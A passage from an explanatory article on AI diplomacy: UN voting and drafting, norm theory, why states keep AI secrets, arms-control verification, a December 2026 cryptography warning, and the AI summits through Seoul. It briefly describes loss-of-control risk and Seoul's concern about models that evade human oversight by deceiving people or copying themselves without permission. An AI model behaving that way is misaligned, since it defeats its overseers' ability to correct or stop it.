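# Multilateral diplomacy on AI risks and national security secrecy

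## What states negotiate about AI risk, and in which forums

In multilateral diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI), groups of governments try to agree on shared rules, statements and institutions for AI. Until 2023, AI was a minor diplomatic subject outside a few specialist forums. According to the UN General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. He said fewer delegations had spoken about climate change or human rights than about AI (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026).

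These negotiations have produced little law. The governments that discuss the dangers of AI also want it for their armed forces and intelligence services, and a safety commitment may require a state to reveal what its systems can do or let others check. So negotiators often narrow the subject before talks begin. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) put the abstentions at 47. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, put them at 42 and noted that the draft left out military use. The committee was divided even on a draft that avoided the most sensitive subject.

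### The risks, and why states might act together

Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, group or government to do harm that would otherwise have been harder or more expensive to do, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. EconoTimes reported that the Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours.

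Another concern is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its operators did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. This concern is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies in very few countries build. Military use covers weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, software that recommends targets, and crises in which machines on both sides react faster than leaders can think. Governments themselves use military AI, so any rules they write for it restrict their own conduct.

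A state can deal with some AI harms on its own, for example by banning a biased hiring tool within its borders and fining whoever sells one. It cannot protect itself in the same way from a pathogen or attack software that somebody made with a model released abroad. Competition adds a further difficulty. Two states may both prefer a world where both test their models carefully to one where neither does, yet each may do best by rushing while the other tests, and each fears being left behind. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it on its own, because each state is still tempted to break the promise.

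Coordination problems are easier to solve. Two militaries that want to avoid an accidental war, for example, need a phone line and a shared understanding of certain signals, and once they agree on these, neither gains by departing from them. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a given risk is more like the race or a coordination problem. Some governments reject the case for global rules altogether. A government that expects to lead, or thinks the dangers are exaggerated, has little reason to accept limits and may suspect that rivals want global rules to slow it down.

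### The Assembly, the Council and the summit

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. The World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2023) explains that recommendations on peace and security and other important questions need a two-thirds majority, that most others need a simple majority, and that the Assembly cannot enforce any of them. Six main committees do the first round of work before the full Assembly, or plenary, decides. The First Committee handles disarmament and security and the Second handles economic matters, which lets states discuss military and civilian AI separately. According to Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*, South Korea and the Netherlands took a resolution on military AI to the First Committee in November 2025. Russia's 2026 draft went to the Second Committee.

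The Security Council has 15 members, and its decisions can legally bind every UN member. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Council has debated AI since 2023, but it cannot impose a limit on the United States or China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI, because each has a veto.

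At a summit, one government chooses the guests, sets the agenda and circulates a text, which the guests endorse or decline. The host may seat company heads alongside presidents. It may also leave out a rival, whereas nobody can leave a member out of the UN General Assembly. But no permanent staff follows up after a summit, and the next host may prefer another subject. States also negotiate in regional organisations such as the Council of Europe, and in meetings under existing treaties, such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

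### The ladder of commitments

These forums produce texts of very different weight.

| Text | Who produces it | What it obliges a state to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The presiding government, on its own authority | Nothing; the other participants need not even agree with it |
| Declaration | The governments that choose to endorse it | Nothing in law; a state that ignores it risks criticism |
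| General Assembly resolution | The Assembly, with or without a vote | Nothing in law, since it recommends; it does direct the UN's own staff and bodies |
| Mandate | The Assembly, or the members of an existing treaty | To keep the talks within a set subject, deadline and legal form; no state has to accept the result |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate it and then ratify it | To carry out its terms under international law while it remains a party |

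A General Assembly resolution can only recommend that a member state test an AI model, but it can create institutions and give them work. In August 2025 the Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Diplomats can spend years deciding whether a body's mandate will cover only discussion, because a body with that mandate cannot produce a treaty.

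Signing a treaty normally signals that a state intends to join it. The state is bound only once it ratifies the treaty, which often requires parliament's approval. Negotiators can also write in a national security exemption, either as a clause or as a limit on the treaty's scope, so that the commitment does not cover defence or intelligence activities. A binding treaty with a wide exemption can therefore commit a defence ministry to less than a non-binding declaration without one.

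### From first draft to final text

Most UN texts begin with one government, the sponsor, which writes a first draft and consults the others before or after submitting it. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for student conferences, describes what follows. The committee goes through the draft passage by passage and provisionally agrees to any wording that everyone accepts. If delegates cannot settle an objection in reasonable time, they put the disputed words in square brackets and move on. The second reading covers only the bracketed words, and further readings follow until no brackets are left. All agreement stays provisional until then, because a delegate may need to see the whole text before accepting any part.

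The guide's sample negotiating text is about chocolate. In it, the European Union and the G-77, a group of developing countries, want to delete the word "Swiss", while the United States, Japan and others will respond on one paragraph after consulting their health ministries. Delegations negotiating a text on AI may need to consult their defence ministries instead.

Much of the bargaining is over verbs. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "encourage" expresses approval of states that act without blaming those that do not. The kind of text matters as much as the verb, because a declaration is not legally binding even if it uses "shall" throughout. For General Assembly resolutions, the United Nations guide ranks "requests" as neutral, "calls upon" as stronger, "urges" as stronger still, and "demands", which is rare, as the strongest.

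Here is how a commitment to share safety test results might weaken over three drafts. The sentence is invented, and no government proposed it.

> *Invented draft 1:* States shall share the results of all safety tests on frontier AI models with the other participants before release.
>
> *Invented draft 2:* States should share [relevant] results of safety tests on frontier AI models with the other participants[, consistent with national security].
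>
> *Invented draft 3:* The participants encourage states to exchange, on a voluntary basis, information on their approaches to safety testing, consistent with national security.

Most of the weakening across the drafts comes from changes other than the verb. The second draft has no deadline, and if the word "relevant" stays in, each state will choose what to send. The third draft replaces "results" with "approaches", so a government could comply by publishing a brochure. The words on national security are no longer in brackets, presumably because the states that disliked them preferred a weak sentence to none. Each change is easy to defend by itself, but together they leave a commitment that no state could credibly accuse another of breaking.

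How much states must weaken a sentence to get it adopted depends on the forum's decision rule. The Geneva talks work by consensus, which means a text is adopted only if no participating state objects, so the most reluctant government determines how strong the wording can be. The UN General Assembly prefers consensus, but any state can ask for a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains this preference by noting that resolutions are only recommendations, and states that did not support one are less likely to carry it out.

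That guide estimates that roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, but the figure is old. The Second Committee voted on nine of 12 drafts on 24 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), and on 12 of 13 the next day, when the AI draft came up. Two days in one committee are weak evidence about the whole Assembly. Still, in March 2026 even the resolution on International Coffee Day went to a vote, passing by 150 to 1 with one abstention, according to the Swiss FDFA's *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026).

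A government that can accept a text but dislikes parts of it may deliver an explanation of position, a short statement for the record. In the Assembly's 80th session, Argentina used one to disassociate itself from every paragraph at odds with its foreign policy and promised the chair a list, according to a United Nations transcript. After a vote, such statements are often more informative than the tally. Ukraine abstained on the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI because it objected to a Russian expert, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The 57 votes against the Russian draft of November 2026 should not be counted as votes against governing AI. EconoTimes reported that the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, while Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described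 its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funds to take part meaningfully in the next global dialogue.

### How outsiders get in

Only states vote at the UN, although companies build frontier AI and many of the people who understand it work in universities. Civil society (non-governmental organisations, academics, unions and campaigns) usually gains access to the UN through accreditation, which is permission to attend. The UN's Economic and Social Council grants standing accreditation, called consultative status, on the advice of a committee of 19 states. A hostile committee member can delay an application for years by continuing to ask questions.

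Consultative status does not give access to the Assembly's own negotiations. The Assembly normally sets the terms of access to each conference in a separate resolution, and UN officials often circulate the list of applicants to all member states for objections. Under the strictest version of this procedure, one government can exclude an applicant without giving a reason. Observer status is a standing right to attend and usually to speak, but not to vote. The Assembly reserves it for non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, with a few exceptions such as the International Committee of the Red Cross.

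Accredited outsiders can attend the open sessions, where delegates read out positions and outsiders may get a few minutes to speak at the end. Delegates mostly settle disputed wording in closed informal meetings. The most useful seat is therefore often inside a national delegation, as a government's adviser, and companies can get one at least as easily as campaigners can. Summits don't follow these rules, because the host decides whom to invite.

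### Norms, and promises without legal force

Most of what states have agreed about AI has little or no legal force, so it matters whether such agreements can change behaviour. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) offers a reason to think they can. It describes a three-stage life cycle for norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave, whether or not they are written into law.

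Norms emerge through persuasion by people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, who name a problem and press governments to adopt their view of it, usually through an organisation. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Once enough states are persuaded, a "norm cascade" begins, in which others adopt the norm even without domestic pressure because they want legitimacy, acceptance or esteem. In the last stage, governments internalise the norm and stop arguing about it.

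Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that an international norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach 20 states, in 1930, and then spread to some 48 more in twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached 60 states in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December, though the United States did not. Many norms never reach a tipping point, including temperance, whose movement shared many organisers with the suffrage campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that their theory does not explain why tipping happens.

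It also matters which states adopt the norm, because it cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. A landmine ban could save many lives without the United States, but a rule on frontier AI that neither the United States nor China accepted would cover hardly any frontier models, even if far more than a third of the world's governments supported it.

Finnemore and Sikkink test whether a norm exists by looking for justifications. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Explanations of position on AI texts are the same kind of evidence. Clear and specific norms also tend to be more effective, so the loss of specificity is one drawback of the shift from "results" to "approaches".

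Governments that share a norm may decline to make it binding because a softer text is easier to agree on. A text's legal force depends on obligation (whether it binds), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct) and delegation (whether a third party interprets or applies it), and states can soften each of these separately. A softer text leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a technology will develop, as is plainly the case with AI. It also intrudes less on sovereignty, a large consideration in matters close to defence, and lets governments with different aims endorse the same text.

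Critics call the result cheap talk, a statement that governments can make without giving anything up and that changes nobody's incentives. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, when these choices make their promises less credible. Governments also tend to endorse what they already meant to do, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence that a promise changed their behavior. If a state breaks a promise about a secret AI system, nobody may notice.

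The best reply is that non-binding commitments can help states coordinate. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, point out that when states need to coordinate, a focal point, one obvious shared answer, is enough to bring compliance. A common definition of an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, would therefore be useful even if no court enforced it. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding “Soft Law”*, argues that soft commitments also have legal and political effects of their own and encourage a trend towards harder ones. Governments behave as if the words matter. Fifty-seven voted against a draft that was non-binding and did not apply to their armed forces, although procedure partly explains those votes.

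The reply is much weaker for the race in frontier AI, where each side gains by secretly cutting corners. A shared phrase does not reduce that temptation. Neither does a treaty, unless the parties can verify that the others are complying, and verification requires the kind of information that governments are least willing to hand over.

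## Why governments keep information about AI secret

A government that refuses to open its AI programme to outsiders may be protecting any of four things, and it would lose something different by revealing each.

A government may keep information about AI secret to hide what its systems can do. If an army disclosed that one of its models could break into a rival's networks, the rival would secure those networks and learn that such a model is possible and worth building. Governments publicize an ability when they want to deter someone, so the abilities that stay secret tend to be those that lose their value once others know of them.

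A government may keep information about AI secret to hide its systems' weaknesses. If a painted sheet can fool a program that recognises tanks, for example, the program is useful only until the enemy finds out. A failure may also embarrass the officials who bought the system, which gives them a reason for secrecy unrelated to defence.

A government may want to keep secret how it uses AI, such as whose messages an intelligence service searches with it or how far commanders rely on software to choose targets. Disclosure would let people under surveillance change their habits. It would also allow courts, parliaments and allies to object to these uses.

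A government may also keep what it knows about a rival's systems secret to avoid revealing how it found out. If it shares proof that the rival has broken a promise, the rival may be able to identify the official who talked or the tapped cable. The government then loses the source, and a human source may go to prison or die.

These secrets are hard to separate in practice. A full report of a safety test on a frontier model, for instance, would reveal both the model's abilities and its failures.

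Governments also keep secrets during negotiations, including the least they would accept. A state that says it needs "encourage" but would accept the stronger "should" will get "encourage" only if nobody finds out. Meeting in private also lets delegates abandon a public position without appearing to lose. But outsiders cannot see who removed a sentence or why, and civil society groups complained of this when a closed group drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Research does not settle how open such talks should be. A *Book Review* (2014) of *Transparency in International Law* reports that the book's co-editor, Peters, concludes that openness in deliberations "always implies a trade-off" and that the effectiveness of existing transparency rules is an "open question". Most of this secrecy loses its purpose once states have agreed on a text, but secrets about the AI systems themselves can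 matter for as long as the agreement lasts.

### What the inspectors would see

Political scientists have studied that longer-lasting problem mainly through weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states so seldom agree to limit their arms when both sides would save money by it. Military spending was about 2.2 per cent of the world's output in 2016, or $2.7 trillion. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. They argue that states refuse inspections because of everything else the inspectors would see.

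In a formal model of arms control, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state can respond to arming, or to the prospect of it, with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own. The two can avoid these outcomes through a deal in which the first state does not arm and the watcher makes concessions in return. For such a deal to work, the watcher must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state does better by complying (the transparency requirement). It must also not learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the other state than to keep the bargain (the security requirement). If each increase in openness reveals a lot of militarily useful information, no level of openness meets both requirements.

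When spies and satellites can detect cheating reliably enough, states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspectors and so exposes no new information. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspections or other cooperation. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an open deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because states could inspect more. Fear of cheating therefore blocks agreement only when states also fear that the inspecting side will exploit what it learns.

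The evidence comes from three settings whose arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end programmes that were no longer running. The places inspectors most needed to see were also vital to Saddam Hussein's safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. His fear that inspections would expose him to his enemies was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether granting an inspection request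 would endanger the regime. Senior US officials were largely unaware of these concerns and read the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls, so the Washington and London naval treaties had no inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspection could have verified a limit on air forces. Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed British weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty noted that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that once France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

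During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964. They succeeded in the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that followed, after satellites had given each side a better view of the other's missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the more encouraging case because the two sides reached agreement even though satellites could not adequately monitor the missiles it covered. These moved on mobile launchers, sometimes at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, US officials asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was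 of the banned type without revealing details of the others. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership concluded that its military had resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

This is good evidence that officials worried about exposure and that agreements tended to follow where they worried little, but weaker evidence about how often exposure was the decisive obstacle. Coe and Vaynman examined only a few negotiations closely, and the 40 per cent measures the size of the arms races, not the share of failures that the trade-off explains. Earlier scholars put more blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home prevail because any inspection strict enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous to accept. The Soviet episode should also make outsiders wary, since a government protecting its defences and one protecting its reputation will give the same reason for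 refusing inspection.

### An illustration with numbers

Even a model much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. The values are invented for illustration.

Let *t* stand for transparency, from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 1, where they see everything. Let *t* also be the chance that they detect cheating. Cheating gains a state *G*, and getting caught costs it *L*. Inspection deters cheating if

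*tL* ≥ *G*.

The agreement is worth *V* to the state, while exposure costs it 20*t*². Because *t* is squared, the first disclosures are cheap and each further one costs more than the last. The state accepts the agreement only if

20*t*² ≤ *V*.

With *G* = 3, *L* = 10 and *V* = 4, deterrence needs a *t* of at least 0.30 and the state will accept a *t* of up to about 0.45, so any value in that range works. If the gain from cheating rises to 5, perhaps because a secret AI programme would win a bigger lead, deterrence needs a *t* of 0.50. At that level, the harm to the state from exposure is 5 and the agreement is worth only 4, so the talks fail even if both governments sincerely want them to succeed.

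| Values (*V* = 4 throughout) | Lowest *t* that deters cheating | Highest *t* the state accepts | Is agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* = 3, *L* = 10, exposure 20*t*² | 0.30 | 0.45 | Yes |
| *G* = 5, *L* = 10, exposure 20*t*² | 0.50 | 0.45 | No |
| *G* = 5, *L* = 12.5, exposure 20*t*² | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes |
| *G* = 5, *L* = 10, exposure 12*t*² | 0.50 | 0.58 | Yes |

In the third row, a heavier penalty makes the agreement possible because states can deter cheating with less inspection. In the fourth row, inspectors see just as much of what they need to check but less of everything else. The INF sensor had that effect, and several technical proposals for checking AI agreements are meant to do the same.

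In the illustration, exposure does a fixed amount of harm. The harm is greater in Coe and Vaynman's model, because what the inspectors learn may tempt their own government to break the deal.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than a battleship

How much inspectors must see depends on the technology. States have limited reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships, all of which have civilian versions, so civilian use alone does not prevent arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that dual use hinders arms control through its effect on information. They classify technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and an inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is deep.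 Using a new qualitative data set on modern weapons technologies, they found the poorest prospects for agreement where both conditions hold.

Frontier AI seems hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and don't resemble anything civilian, with cyber weapons, and AI is more like cyber weapons. A satellite can spot a big data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are training a customer-service model or a planning tool for an air force. An inspector with enough access to find out might also be able to copy the model or learn its developer's methods.

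Negotiators sometimes leave the most sensitive sites out of an agreement. The nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They defend the omission because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, so requiring more transparency might have prevented any deal. A similar agreement on AI would cover civilian models and exempt the armed forces, as the Russian draft of November 2026 did. It would be easier to sign than a wider agreement, but it would leave military programmes unmonitored.

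### Telling an international body in confidence

In principle, a trusted third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman mention this option but note that states may doubt the third party's impartiality or expect a rival to infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

A related problem arises when one state already knows that another has cheated. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma, because publishing the evidence would help to enforce the rules but also let the cheat and others adapt. When President Kennedy's administration released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it rallied support at home and put the Soviet Union under pressure abroad. But the CIA complained in a memorandum the following year that the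 Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept them to itself, although officials recognised that publicity would help other states to act.

Carnegie and Carson argue that blacking out the sensitive parts of intelligence seldom helps, and that an international organisation should instead receive intelligence in confidence and act on it without circulating it. They tested this idea using statistics, interviews with officials and archival research on war crimes, trade, investment and nuclear weapons, and gathered data on 106 organisations. In one of their clearest examples, the United States helped to establish and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but withheld evidence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal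 offered states new assurances of confidentiality, US officials handed over intelligence that helped prosecutors to indict Slobodan Milošević.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied the intelligence that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They used new data on this sharing and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is what one would expect if confidentiality works. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality alone, because the agency changed in other ways too. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described a "slow-motion revolution" at the agency after 1991, when inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden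 from them and began to rely more on outside information.

That reliance has its own dangers. After somebody leaked a graph to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment warned that poorly vetted or carelessly handled material would damage the agency's credibility. Carnegie and Carson also concede a political drawback, because governments with large intelligence services decide what the organisation sees and can pass on evidence against enemies while withholding evidence about friends. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but still considers it critical to effective verification.

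AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. A government that learns something alarming about AI can tell its allies through classified channels, tell everyone, or tell nobody. In December 2026 the United States shared a little with its allies through classified channels and a little with the public.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA is the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and they did not name the algorithms at risk or describe the discoveries. The same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their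 move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Britain backed the warning a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he said that questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. Outsiders could not tell whether British cryptographers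 had worked through the mathematics themselves or were repeating what the NSA had told them, so they could not judge how much Britain's endorsement added to the NSA's warning.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which the companies said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the flaws did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were unrelated to research on those standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November, which many people had confused with the warning. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the flaws.

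By then others had begun to guess, and Soghoian (2026) collected their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that the two main families of encryption on today's web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance that a widely used family of codes might be open to attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, a news report on the warning, pointed out that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken those algorithms. But even careful advice about a secret can give readers material for such inferences. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. On 6 December the affected standards were still unnamed,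 according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

It was probably reasonable to ask other countries to act on this, because acting meant doing sooner what they already planned to do. Britain did not even change its timetable, under which the most important systems must move by the end of 2030. A government that accuses a rival of cheating on an AI agreement asks other countries for much more, perhaps sanctions or an end to the agreement, and its word alone would be a poor basis for either.

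### When secrecy is worth its price

Secrecy about unpatched flaws is the easiest kind to justify. Publishing an attack on widely used encryption helps criminals and spies immediately, while defenders may need years to replace their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are moving quickly, expect to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. Some test results deserve similar protection, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would partly serve as instructions for making one. An agency that exposes an informant to prove one violation may also lose its means of learning about later ones.

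This kind of secrecy gains time, though perhaps not much. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, and they concede in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A foreign laboratory may find the same weaknesses before ordinary users learn which systems to replace.

Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected, because few people can check a classified claim. Coe and Vaynman recount that in 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not trouble them because Iraq was good at hiding things. Analysts could easily reason about a rival's AI programme in the same way. If they assume the worst and their government speeds up its own programme, the rival's analysts will have a real acceleration to report, and each side will be racing partly because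 of its own guesses. More openness might calm both sides, but in Coe and Vaynman's model neither can safely open up first if exposure would harm it enough.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them. If so, an expensive rush has taken the place of years of orderly replacement. He offers no evidence that the NSA knew, and only people with access to classified information could say. A similar suspicion arose in 2014, when Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself.

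Soghoian wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in such decisions. They would have to see the evidence first, and probably promise not to talk about it. He understands that the experts who know about the 2026 discoveries have already made that promise, and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they break it.

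## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi, and endorsed at least one non-binding declaration at each. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, while the declarations' warnings about severe risk weakened and then disappeared. Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where both the United States and China endorsed the main text.

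| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Strongest wording on severe risk | Main promise | Military and security use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To study frontier risks together and meet again | No mention |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU; not China | "severe risks" from models that help to make weapons of mass destruction or "evade human oversight" | To work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Some passages cover only "commercially or publicly available" models |
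| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK | Risks to the integrity of information | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs | A footnote limits the text to civilian uses |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | To "take note" of voluntary initiatives | No mention |

### Bletchley Park

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China, India and Brazil among the participants, but not Russia. The participants agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and loss of control as possible causes, and were especially concerned about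 cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The governments' promises were much weaker than their warning. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to meet again in 2024, and to support shared research, which led to the International AI Safety Report. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

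The declaration neither mentions nor exempts armed forces and intelligence agencies. It defines frontier AI by what a model can do, regardless of who owns it, so its wording would cover a model built by a defence ministry. Probably few of the governments intended that, and they discuss military AI at separate summits, but a critic could still have quoted the declaration to a defence minister.

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group discussed testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China, which had joined the other governments in warning of catastrophe. Limiting the discussion to allies and partners fits governments' worry about what tests would expose.

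Shortly before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, had criticised the guest list in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity, saying it gave big technology companies too much influence, shut out the workers and communities whom AI already affected, and paid too much attention to speculative dangers. The demand for a wider agenda therefore came partly from campaigners and predated the first agreed text.

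### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "inter-related goals", which began the change of theme.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a more detailed statement. The countries included Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had all endorsed the Bletchley text. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, notes that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions, but it does not explain why China is not listed as endorsing the statement.

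The ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe" risks where the Bletchley governments had written "catastrophic". But their text, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was more useful for writing rules because it described two abilities that could be tested for. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

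They also planned to work with companies and academics on thresholds, the points at which such abilities would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. The British press release announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, the ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, whose declaration contains no thresholds.

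Two of the limits in the ministers' statement matter for national security. The ministers recognised a duty to set up risk management for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that an intelligence agency builds for its own use. The sentence on weapons concerns non-state actors, so it does not cover governments that use AI in their own weapons programmes, although the ministers did reaffirm the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The passages on outside evaluation and on loss of human control have neither limit. This difference may have been negotiated, or it may be an oversight.

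### The company promises made in Seoul

Companies made the strongest promises of the summit series. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
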